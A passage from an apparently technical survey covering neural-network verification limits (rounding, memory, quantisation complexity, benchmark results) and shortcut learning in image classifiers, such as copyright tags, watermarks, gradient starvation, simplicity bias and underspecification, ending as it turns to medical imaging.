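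The organisers scored the main benchmarks twice, because some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another that rounded numbers differently. They counted 62 wrong or unsupported answers when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly on their own machine, and 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. Most of these came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches near those that give the most extreme outputs. Its "no counterexample" verdict is not a proof, and its author describes the tool as unsound. Without SobolBox, the totals are 7 and 58. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule. Kaulen and colleagues' longer-term goal is for every verifier to produce a written proof that a separate program can check.

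Memory also limits what can be proved. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN run on graphics processors, and the weights and bounds have to fit on one of them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the work between two processors. For their largest network, which had 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 units, this cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor. In this test of memory use, they computed bounds for input changes of up to 0.01 but did not report proving any property of the network.

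They did report a proof for a photograph classifier from the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where α-CROWN's bounds were enough without any splitting. But a single processor proved the same property with slightly less memory, so adding a second processor had not extended what could be proved. The weights took up little of the memory. In a six-layer digit classifier they used 1.5 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes used about 1.5 gigabytes when the verifier handled 4,096 subproblems at once, because each subproblem needs its own slopes. Storing the weights more efficiently therefore saves little memory.

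### Real numbers and machine numbers

The proofs described so far mostly treat a network as a function of real numbers. Computers round after every operation, usually to about seven significant digits, so a property that holds for the real-number function can fail for the program. Manino, Farias and colleagues illustrate this in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) with SoftSign, a non-linear step that computes x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x increases. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but when the input rises to about 15.000003, the output falls to 0.93749994.

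That drop is tiny, but errors add up across millions of operations, and even the order in which a machine adds three numbers can change the result. Manino and colleagues, citing earlier studies, write that these differences are large enough to invalidate many proofs that neural-network verifiers produce. Some verifiers allow for rounding. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, say that its bounds remain valid for machine arithmetic.

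A more thorough remedy is to verify the code that will actually run. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 test programs in C, ranging from a single non-linear step to whole networks with up to 170,000 weights. They knew the right verdict for each program in advance, for instance from trying every possible input. They ran eight leading verifiers for ordinary software on these programs. On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and no verdict for the rest. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

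In theory, machine arithmetic need not make the problem harder. In a **quantised** network, weights, inputs and results all come from a number format with a limited number of bits. Alsmann and colleagues proved that searching for a counterexample in such networks is still NP-complete, whether the property is expressed in linear inequalities or can refer to individual bits.

The problem becomes harder in one of the settings they considered, where the user supplies a network with exact weights and separately names a number format, such as "use numbers of n bits", and the property refers to individual bits. A short description can then stand for extremely long numbers. Henzinger and colleagues had shown in 2021 that this version is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe includes problems harder than any in NP.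 Alsmann and colleagues complain that readers have blamed quantisation for this, and they blame the richer language for properties instead. Their own results suggest that the bit-level property and the separately named format are both needed, because the problem remains NP-complete if either is absent.

They conclude that sound verifiers for quantised networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with existing ones. This claim is about how the worst case grows with problem size, so it is compatible with the very poor performance on real code that Manino and colleagues found.

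### Nobody can write "this is a horse"

Even if all these obstacles disappeared and a verifier could check any property of any network in a minute, the user would still have to supply the property. For a horse classifier, D would be the set of all possible images, and S would have to require the answer "horse" exactly when the image shows a horse. Nobody can write that condition in terms of pixel values, for the reason Bollig gives for dogs.

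A robustness certificate avoids the problem by relying on a label that a person has already given. If a person has labeled a photograph as a horse, an almost identical image must show a horse too. But a second photograph of the same horse, taken from a step to the left, differs from the first by much more than 1/255 in thousands of pixels, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

Some of the competition's benchmarks try to cover more realistic changes by using another network to define what an image shows. In one, a generator draws the view from a car, with another vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a separate network, the estimator, estimates that distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate is close to the chosen distance for a range of distances and surroundings. α,β-CROWN solved all 21 instances. In such a proof, "a vehicle 20 metres ahead" means whatever the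 generator draws when the input is 20. The generator was also trained, and if its pictures carry an accidental sign of the distance, such as a change in the brightness of the sky, the estimator could rely on it and still satisfy the property.

A classifier can be provably robust and still rely on the wrong evidence. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and one corner pixel, the tag, is 1 in every horse picture in a collection and 0 in every other picture. A made-up classifier answers "horse" if the tag is above 0.5 and ignores all other pixels, including those that show the horse. If every pixel in a picture changes by less than 0.5, a tag of 1 stays above 0.5 and a tag of 0 stays below it, so the answer stays the same. This proof gives a robustness certificate for every picture in the collection, and the certified changes are up to 127 times larger than those in the ViT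 benchmark.

A classifier that relied on the visible horse could not get that certificate. Changes just below 0.5 can turn any photograph into an almost uniform grey in which nobody could see an animal, so a classifier that still answers "horse" must be using something else. A very large certificate for an image classifier is therefore a reason to look for a cue like the tag. But a small certificate doesn't rule out such a cue, as the earlier watermark example showed.

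Verification can expose the tag if somebody specifies the property that changing the tag pixel alone never changes the answer. A verifier would refute it immediately. The same approach could work for a hospital's marker on an X-ray. Let D contain every version of one film in which the corner with the marker may hold any pixel values while the rest stays the same. A proof that the diagnosis is the same throughout D would show that nothing in that corner could change it. This would be stronger than a counterfactual test with a few replacement markers, but it would apply to only one film at a time, and the hospital may have left other traces elsewhere in the image.

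### Where narrow properties are worth proving

Engineers can state precise requirements when a network's inputs are a few physical quantities. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has 300 units, five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. A requirement can list ranges for the inputs and restrict the advisory within them, without defining what an aircraft looks like. For example, it can forbid a sharp turn when the other aircraft is very far away.

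Four of the benchmark's ten properties apply to every network, so there are 186 instances in all. The first attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025 three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum, each solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. Each counterexample gives engineers the exact values of the five inputs at which a network violates the property.

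Collins Aerospace contributed a similar benchmark, whose networks use sensor readings to estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Some properties require the estimate to stay stable when a few readings change, some require it to move in the expected direction, and some require it to stay within a given range under given conditions. Six of the seven verifiers solved all 62 instances, and 23 of the properties were false.

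Engineers could set requirements of this kind for a medical model that estimated risk from a dozen blood values, such as that the estimated risk must not fall when a certain value rises. For an X-ray classifier, they can specify that small changes to the image, or any change in one corner of it, must not alter the diagnosis. But they cannot write down which arrangements of pixels are pneumonia, so for that they still depend on labelled examples and on whatever else those examples have in common.

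## How can a correct prediction rest on the wrong evidence?

In a collection of photographs that computer-vision researchers used for years, about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a small copyright tag near the bottom edge, and one classifier learned to recognise horses by the tag. This has become a standard example of the Clever Hans effect, although people who retell it often name the wrong classifier.

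### The horse pictures

The collection, PASCAL VOC 2007, contains 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used it to compare a deep network with a Fisher-vector model, an older kind of classifier. A Fisher-vector model describes many small patches of a picture by the directions of their edges and summarises how they differ from 256 typical patches. It does this for the whole picture and for seven parts of it. A single weighted sum of the results then determines whether the answer is "horse".

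The researchers scored both models by average precision, which is high when a model ranks the pictures that contain an object above those that don't. Across all 20 kinds of object, the deep network averaged 72% and the Fisher-vector model 60%. For sheep, the scores were 74% and 50%. For horses, they were 81.6% and 80.5%, so on the scores alone the two models seemed about equally good at recognising them.

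Attribution maps showed otherwise. The mapping method starts from a model's output and works backwards, dividing it among the pixels so that their shares add up to the output. For one horse picture, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher-vector model's map highlighted almost only the bottom left corner. The researchers looked closely at that corner and found the tag. They then found similar tags on about 20% of the horse pictures.

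Largely the same team returned to the case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). When they edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher-vector model no longer detected a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher-vector model correctly detected no horse in it, but detected one after they pasted the tag into the corner. These are individual examples. Broader evidence comes from the model's average map for horse pictures, which also highlights the lower left corner.

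Both papers report that the Fisher-vector model used the tag and the deep network did not, although popular accounts often say the deep network did. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain the difference partly by the data. The deep network had first been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with categories for zebras and chestnut horses, so it already had features that responded to the animal. The Fisher-vector model was trained only on PASCAL VOC.

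The deep network also used a shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. It needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. In aeroplane photographs, this usually added plain strips of blue sky, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers missed the shortcut when they inspected the maps by eye, and found it only after sorting the maps automatically.

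### Watermarks in ImageNet

Some photographs in ImageNet also have tags. The dataset contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and developers commonly train a network on it before adapting the network to their own task. Many of its pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), VGG16, a widely distributed deep network, uses these characters to predict "carton". Deep networks can therefore learn the kind of cue that the deep network in the horse study ignored.

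In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) looked for the same effect in other categories. They took 998 ImageNet pictures, stamped seven random characters on a copy of each, and ran both versions through 20 popular networks. For each category, they measured how reliably its score alone separated the stamped pictures from the plain ones.

Chinese characters had a much larger effect than Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits. The other scripts most affected categories where one would expect text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". The categories affected by Chinese characters included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no such connection to text. In one network, GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 category scores were sensitive to the characters.

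A score can change without changing the answer. But Li and colleagues, cited by Bykov and colleagues, found that putting a transparent Chinese watermark on ImageNet's validation pictures reduced performance by 10.6% on average. Bykov and colleagues also cite evidence that this sensitivity can persist after developers adapt a network to a new task, so a developer could inherit the shortcut from pictures that were never in their own data.

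### Separating the cue from the evidence

The tag and the animal had occurred together in the horse pictures, and the two edits separated them. This suggests calling a model **right for the wrong reason** when it answers correctly but follows a spurious cue instead of the evidence once the two are separated.

Let f(e, c) be the model's answer, where e is what the picture shows and c is whether it has a tag. f(horse, tag) is "horse" whether the model uses the animal or the tag. To find out which it uses, we can test it on an untagged horse, f(horse, no tag), and a tagged car, f(car, tag). Of these two pictures, a model that uses the animal answers "horse" only for the untagged horse, and a model that uses the tag answers "horse" only for the tagged car.

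Both tests are necessary. Suppose a model outputs "horse" if it detects either a horse or a tag. Removing the tag from horse pictures never changes its output, so it passes the first test, but it fails the second because it labels a tagged car "horse". A model that requires both a horse and a tag passes the second test and fails the first.

An edit can also change a model's answer for an unrelated reason, such as the retouched patch looking odd. This is somewhat less likely in the horse study, because the deep network received the same edited picture and still found the horse.

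Researchers have built test sets on this principle. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022), one test set has a symbol stamped on every chest X-ray that shows a given condition, and another has it on every X-ray that doesn't. A model that relies heavily on the symbol should do very well on the first and very badly on the second. *SwordBench* (2026) uses pairs of ImageNet photographs that differ only in a watermark.

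### When the wrong rule scores higher

Suppose a developer has 500 pictures of horses and 500 of other things. A tag appears on 98% of the horse pictures and 2% of the others. The developer has to choose between two models. One answers "horse" whenever there is a tag. The other uses only the animal's appearance and is right 95% of the time, both on horses and on other things, with or without a tag.

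| Group | Pictures | Accuracy of tag rule | Accuracy of honest detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses with a tag | 490 | 100% | 95% |
| Horses without a tag | 10 | 0% | 95% |
| Others with a tag | 10 | 0% | 95% |
| Others without a tag | 490 | 100% | 95% |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 98% | 95% |

The tag rule gets 490 + 490 = 980 pictures right, and the detector gets 950. A developer who chooses by accuracy will pick the tag rule, and an internal test will support that choice.

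On untagged pictures, however, the tag rule finds no horses. If half of these pictures show horses, its accuracy is 50%, the same as always answering "not a horse". The detector is still 95% accurate. Worst-group accuracy ranks the models correctly, with 0% for the tag rule and 95% for the detector.

But the developer has to know about the tags to compute worst-group accuracy. The estimate is also rough, because two of the groups have only ten pictures each. The detector will misclassify one of those twenty pictures on average, and a single error there gives a measured worst-group accuracy of 90%.

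More generally, if a fraction p of the horses and a fraction q of the other pictures have a tag, the tag rule's accuracy on equal numbers of both is

(p + 1 − q) / 2.

On a test set with equal numbers of horse and non-horse images, a classifier that looks only for the source tag beats a 95% accurate horse detector if the tag's frequency is more than 90 percentage points higher in horse images than in the others. In PASCAL VOC, about 20% of horse images had the tag and almost no other images did, so the tag alone would have given an accuracy of only about 60% on such a set. The Fisher-vector model must have used other features as well.

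### Degrees of reliance

Lapuschkin and colleagues identified some of those other things by grouping the model's attribution maps with a clustering method called SpRAy. Two of the four groups they found for horses centred on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The model used the horse and rider in the third group, and wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding in the fourth. It therefore relied on the tag for only some of its correct answers.

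A model can also combine a cue with proper evidence in a single picture. Let s be the score that the animal's appearance contributes, and suppose that a tag adds r to it. The model answers "horse" when

s + r·t > 0,

where t is 1 if there is a tag and 0 otherwise. The tag makes a difference only when s lies between −r and 0. If r is small, these are a few doubtful pictures, and a counterfactual test on clear ones will not reveal any reliance. If r is very large, every tagged picture becomes a horse.

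Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, showed that networks can vary widely in how much they rely on an irrelevant cue. They trained networks on handwritten digits after giving a fifth of the images of one digit a distinctive colour. All the networks were about 99% accurate on test images coloured in the same way. When the researchers coloured every test image, some networks lost only a little accuracy, but others fell to about 10% because they labelled almost every image as the same digit.

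Anders and colleagues also found a watermark on some of ImageNet's garbage truck pictures. Attribution maps highlighted it strongly, but when the researchers added it to all the validation pictures, accuracy barely changed. Adding the characters from the carton pictures had a clearer effect. A map can therefore correctly show that a model uses a cue in some pictures without showing how much the cue can lower accuracy on others.

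*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) measures how much one network relies on two cues, the background and a watermark, in pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the pictures, and the watermark in 90%. The network scored 98.9% on new pictures made in the same way, but 66.5% on its worst group. A rule that used only the background would have scored zero on its worst group, so the network must also have used the birds themselves. On the paper's scale of reliance, the background scored 4.4 and the watermark 2.6.

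### When is context legitimate evidence?

A copyright tag is clearly the wrong evidence for a horse, because it isn't part of the animal. Water is a less clear case for boats, since most boats are on water and one could reasonably argue that a good model should use that. Bach and colleagues found that the Fisher-vector model recognised boats mainly by the water below them. A picture of a shipwreck on land produced strong evidence against a boat, and the model classified it as "aeroplane", whereas the deep network still responded to the outline of the wreck.

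The objection is stronger than it may seem, and it applies even to the tag. In the example with 1,000 pictures, a tag is 98/2 = 49 times as common on horses as on other pictures. A "yes" from the honest detector is 95/5 = 19 times as common. Suppose the detector answers "no" but there is a tag. The odds are even to begin with, so (if the detector's errors have nothing to do with the tags) Bayes' rule gives

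1 × 49 × (1/19) ≈ 2.6

to 1 in favour of a horse. In the opposite case, with a "yes" from the detector and no tag, the odds are 2.6 to 1 against. Someone who knew only the detector's answer and whether there was a tag, and who wanted to be right as often as possible on this collection, should ignore the detector and follow the tag every time.

The factor of 49 is specific to this collection, though. Where tags are equally common on pictures with and without horses, the factor is 1, and the detector is the better guide. Two developers with the same task and data could therefore rightly disagree about whether a cue is spurious, because they plan to use their models in different places.

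Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction often depends on expectations and expert knowledge, and some of their examples are debatable. They treat the cutting pattern on ImageNet's jigsaw puzzles as an artefact, and report that a network's accuracy fell sharply when they added the pattern to other pictures. But a photograph of a dog with jigsaw cuts all over it looks like a jigsaw puzzle of a dog. The pattern is arguably what makes the object a puzzle, so the network may have applied the right rule to pictures whose original labels no longer fitted.

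Camera traps provide a more practical case. Biologists leave these cameras in one place to photograph wildlife when motion or heat triggers them. The background hardly changes, and each location has its own mix of species. The background therefore helps predict which animal will appear at a familiar location, but at a new one it may be useless or misleading.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how well a network classifies animals at new locations. Their dataset had 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 categories of animal. They trained the network on pictures taken at ten locations on even days, then tested it on pictures from the same locations on odd days and on pictures from nine new locations. The table gives the percentage of images containing an animal that the network misclassified.

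| Input | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The error more than doubled in both cases. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Adding more training pictures from the same places helped little. In a separate experiment on cropped images, using all the training pictures instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

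The study only partly supports the conclusion that the network had learned to recognise places instead of animals. If the scenery around the animal were the whole explanation, cropping it away should have removed most of the relative increase in error, and it didn't. A crop still includes some ground and vegetation, and the locations also differed in lighting, type of camera and viewing angle. Beery and colleagues did not put the same animal in front of different backgrounds, as a counterfactual test would require. They showed that the network did much worse in new places, but not which cues were responsible. Researchers still use these pictures for tests of this kind, and *WildIng* (2026) combines them with photographs from the African savanna.

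A biologist who will keep the same ten cameras where they are can reasonably let a model use the background, and should expect error rates like those in the first column. A biologist who plans to set up cameras elsewhere should expect rates like those in the second. Even if the cameras stay put, there may be a reason to avoid using the background if they are meant to detect a species where nobody has seen it before. The background is then evidence against the right answer, just as the missing tag is for an untagged horse.

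## Why does training settle on such cues?

A copyright tag can lower the average training loss just as the outline of a horse can. Which feature a network ends up using depends largely on how fast each one lowers the loss and how much loss remains after the network has learned the fastest one.

### The first step of training

Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, is enough to show this. Let the label y be +1 for a horse and −1 for anything else. The model computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "horse" if s is positive. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−ys)), which is small when s is far from zero and has the same sign as y.

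Suppose that the true feature x₁ always equals y. The spurious feature x₂ has size 4 and agrees with the label in 98% of the examples, so it equals 4y in those and −4y in the other 2%. Both weights start at zero. Training raises each weight in proportion to the average, over all examples, of

y·x / (1 + e^(ys)),

where x is the feature that the weight multiplies. (This is the gradient of the loss with its sign reversed.) At the start every score is zero, so the denominator is 2, and the averages are

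- for w₁: 1/2 = 0.5
- for w₂: (0.98 · 4 − 0.02 · 4)/2 = 1.92.

If training adds these amounts to the weights, the true feature contributes 0.5 to the size of each score and the spurious one contributes 1.92 · 4 = 7.68, about 15 times as much. In the majority cases, the two contributions add up to 8.18 in favour of the right answer. In the minority cases, they oppose each other, leaving a score of 7.18 in favour of the wrong answer. After one step, the model is 98% accurate but gets every minority case wrong.

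The cue dominates because of its size, which affects both the gradient and the score. If x₂ had size 1, the contributions would be 0.5 and 0.48, and the model would narrowly get the minority cases right. At any size above about 1.02, it gets them wrong. A bright watermark in a fixed place is a large feature in this sense. A horse can stand anywhere and face either way, so it produces only a weak signal in any fixed weighted sum of pixels.

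### Gradient starvation

The factor 1/(1 + e^(ys)) determines how much each example contributes to training. It starts at 0.5 for every example. After the first step it is about 0.0003 for the majority and 0.999 for the minority, so the 98% of examples that the cue explains barely affect the weights.

If the cue always agreed with the label, there would be no minority of examples to correct the model. The second step would raise w₁ by only 0.0002, compared with 0.38 if the cue were absent. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect **gradient starvation**, in which learning one feature early removes the gradient the network needs to learn another.

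With the 2% of exceptions included, logistic regression does recover. Errors on the exceptions keep changing the weights, and after roughly 70 such steps the model classifies them correctly, because x₁ is the only feature that can fit them. A deep network, however, has enough weights to memorise a few exceptions one by one and keep using the cue for everything else.

Pezeshki and colleagues defined the idea precisely in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and occur together in the same examples. The proof covers only two classes, two weakly linked features and extremely wide networks, which behave almost like linear functions of their weights, so they also tested ordinary networks.

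In one test, a network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. They also made a quarter of the labels wrong, which limits any rule based on shape to 75% accuracy. The network reached 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. An identical network trained on grey digits reached 73.0% on its test images, so the shapes were learnable. A rule based on colour alone could score at most 90% in training, which suggests that the network had also memorised some of the exceptions.

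The researchers then added a penalty on large scores, which stops the well-fitted examples from losing all their influence. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. On blank images that showed only the reversed colour, both networks were right just 9.4% of the time, so the second network had learned the colour too. Unlike the first, it had also learned the shapes. This is good evidence that starvation is the mechanism, although the researchers tuned the penalty using the test images.

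The same training method did badly at telling blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. A standard network was 94.6% accurate on average but 40.4% on blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training pictures.

Pezeshki and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network trained on the book can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows, and both give zero loss. They think the harm comes from failing to learn chess, not from learning to follow the arrows. They also point out that starvation can help when the dominant feature is as reliable in use as in training, because ignoring the weaker features protects the network from fitting noise.

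### Simple features first

A feature can be quick to learn because it is simple, as well as because its values are large. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) used constructed data in which each feature's simplicity could be measured exactly, by counting the straight cuts needed to separate the two classes. For the simple feature, one class had values from −1 to −0.1 and the other from 0.1 to 1, so one cut was enough. For a complex feature, the classes alternated in five bands, which takes four cuts. Each example had one simple feature and 49 complex ones, and any one of the fifty was enough to classify every example correctly.

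To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers replaced a feature's values with values from randomly chosen examples. Scrambling the simple feature this way reduced the network's ability to rank one class above the other to chance, but scrambling all the complex features at once did not affect it. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy after the researchers removed the simple feature from the data.

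In a second experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Swapping the vehicles had no effect on their scores, although one of the four, GoogLeNet, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when they were the only cue.

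In both experiments, the simple feature predicted the labels at least as well as the complex ones. Shah and colleagues also weakened the simple feature so that no rule based on it could exceed 95% accuracy, while the complex features still predicted the labels perfectly. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not help. Here the preference for simplicity lowered even the internal test score, so it can't be explained as a rational response to the data.

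These are extreme results from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used such data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. Their own definition and proof cover only networks with one hidden layer. Nobody can list the features in natural photographs, let alone count their pieces. The bias can still do harm where there is no obvious cue. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a network can perform worse on one group than another just because the first group's examples are more complex for it, even when there are equal numbers of both.

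How simple a rule is also depends on the network. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the architecture, the training data, the loss and the method of adjusting the weights together determine which rules are easy to learn. Their network that sorted stars from moons by position had a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken that shortcut.

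But convolutional networks have their own bias toward surface texture. Standard ones classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to the task, since a network can sort pictures into categories using only a feature that tells them apart, without learning everything that makes a cat a cat. They compare this to the blocking effect, in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light may fail to learn a second signal that predicts the food equally well.

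### Equal scores, different rules

Repeating a training run with the same data and method often produces a different shortcut, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure **underspecified** if it can produce many models that do equally well on the internal test but behave differently elsewhere. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet fifty times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Accuracy on the internal test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

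Their most informative medical example is a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. It used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from creatinine, a substance in the blood. Staff usually measure it in the morning, but they also measure it at other times in patients who need closer watching. The time of a test and the other tests ordered with it can therefore show that staff are already worried about a patient. Testing habits also differ between hospitals.

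The researchers trained 15 models, with five seeds for each of three types of network. On the internal test, all 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a scale where higher is better. The researchers then shifted the recorded times and deleted blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread further apart. These changes affected one model far more than another that differed only in its seed, and most of the decisions that changed in the two models were for different patients or times.

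The time of day partly reflects hospital routine, but kidney function also varies over the day, so some reaction to it is legitimate. However, a model trained without the time stamps did just as well on the internal test, so relying on them had not improved accuracy there, and the training data did not require it.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that detects eye disease in diabetics. They trained ten versions, which again differed only in their random start. Performance varied more between versions on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 images in the standard test. The difference was larger than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007).

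In the tag example, the detector that used the right evidence scored lower, so training did not select it. With an underspecified procedure, such a model may score as high as one that relies on a shortcut, and which one the developer gets is a matter of luck. A check for shortcuts therefore applies only to the weights that were checked. A developer who retrains the model, even with the same code and data, has to repeat the check.

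### Shortcuts without labels

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that shortcuts can arise even in training without class labels. Many current models start with this kind of training, in which they learn to turn each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, so that related images receive similar lists. Developers then train small classifiers on these lists.

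Their medical example is PubMedCLIP, a radiology version of the general image model CLIP, trained by matching images to their captions. The researchers trained a classifier on its representations to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. All the positive images and some of the negative ones came from a collection on GitHub, and the remaining negatives came from the US National Institutes of Health. Accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. The classifier got every image from the Institutes right. On the GitHub images, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative cases.

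That 40% is 10 of 25 images, and it doesn't by itself show that the first stage caused the problem. Every positive image came from GitHub, so the classifier could also have learned to treat GitHub's style as a sign of disease during the labelled stage. The evidence of a problem in PubMedCLIP itself comes from an attribution method that shows which parts of two images make their representations similar. For pairs of films from COVID-19 patients, those parts were the written annotations.

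The tests on everyday photographs are cleaner. The researchers used several representations to sort trucks into eight types, then inserted a logo into every test picture, so the logo no longer indicated any type. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% with CLIP, but only from 83.8% to 83.2% with a similar network trained on class labels. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text restored accuracy on the pictures with logos to 85.0%.

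Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, ignored the logos, but in pictures of fish they responded to the people holding the fish. On a balanced set of pictures that all contained people, accuracy in naming the fish fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

Kauffmann and colleagues trace these differences to the training tasks. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and writing inside a picture helps with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to recognise two crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is often enough to match them. Removing the class labels therefore changes which incidental cues are useful but doesn't eliminate them. A flaw at this stage also spreads further, because every classifier built on the representation can inherit it.

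The effect also occurs beyond representations. One simple method for finding faulty factory products measures how far a product's picture is from pictures of good products. It missed 4% of the defects at first, but 26% after the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the images. The method had been relying partly on fine pixel noise, which the better shrinking smoothed away.

### Do more data, larger models or pre-training help?

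More data of the same kind doesn't change the first step of training. The averages in the example are 0.5 and 1.92 whether there are a thousand pictures or a billion. Data from other sources can change them if the cue is less reliable there, but the agreement between a cue of size 4 and the label has to fall from 98% to about 53% before the true feature contributes more after the first step. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large and varied collections contain many opportunities to learn such cues. Some training methods give more weight to small groups of examples, usually after someone has identified the groups.

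Larger models can make the problem worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) that enlarging a network well beyond the size needed to fit all its training data could lower the average error but raise the error on minority groups. They link this to a tendency for training to find solutions that memorise few examples, since a network that follows the cue has to memorise only the examples where the cue fails.

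Recent evidence from language models is less alarming, but it doesn't show that larger models avoid the problem. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares three sizes of the Tülu 3 model, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, which all learned their style of answering from the same examples. All three picked up accidental patterns in those examples. For instance, they tended to leave out the usual introductory sentence when a request contained the words "Write a Python function". The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

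*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that also take images on 124 spurious patterns and found that even the best often relied on them. Extra training on artificial examples helped with patterns that were new to the models, but somewhat reduced their overall performance.

Letting a model reason longer before it answers can make it more or less accurate. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested language models on predicting students' grades from facts about their lives. Without worked examples, Claude Opus 4 became less accurate as it reasoned longer, while Qwen3-32B improved. Where accuracy fell, longer reasoning made the predictions depend less on hours of study and more on sleep and stress.

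The recent literature offers less evidence that better models help. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier work which concluded that more accurate image models rely less on backgrounds, and a finding that the training data affects reliance on spurious features more than the training method does. D'Amour and colleagues provide more direct figures, comparing ResNet-50 with a larger network that had first trained on 300 million other images. The larger network was right on 55.5% of the heavily pixelated pictures, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50, and on 52.0% of photographs of objects in unusual settings, compared with 25.9%. But copies of the larger network still differed much more on such pictures than on the internal test, so pre-training had not removed the role of chance.

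How pre-training affects a shortcut depends on which features it strengthens. If the true feature in the first example also had size 4, it would contribute 8 to the score after one step, the cue would contribute 7.68, and the model would classify the minority cases correctly from the beginning. Something like this probably happened with the horse pictures, where the network pre-trained on ImageNet's animals ignored the tag. CLIP's pre-training strengthened its response to writing, which is the wrong feature to strengthen in a model that will read annotated X-rays.

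## What have medical image models been found to rely on?

A chest X-ray shows the patient's anatomy, but also the letter a radiographer placed beside the patient, the contrast settings of one manufacturer's machine, and sometimes a tube that a doctor inserted. These details often correlate with the diagnosis, because sick people attend different hospitals from healthy people, are imaged on different machines, and receive treatment. The best-known cases of models relying on such details date from before 2022, but two studies from 2026, one on tumour slides and one on a new type of scanner, report the same fault in more recent work.

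### The hospital as a clue

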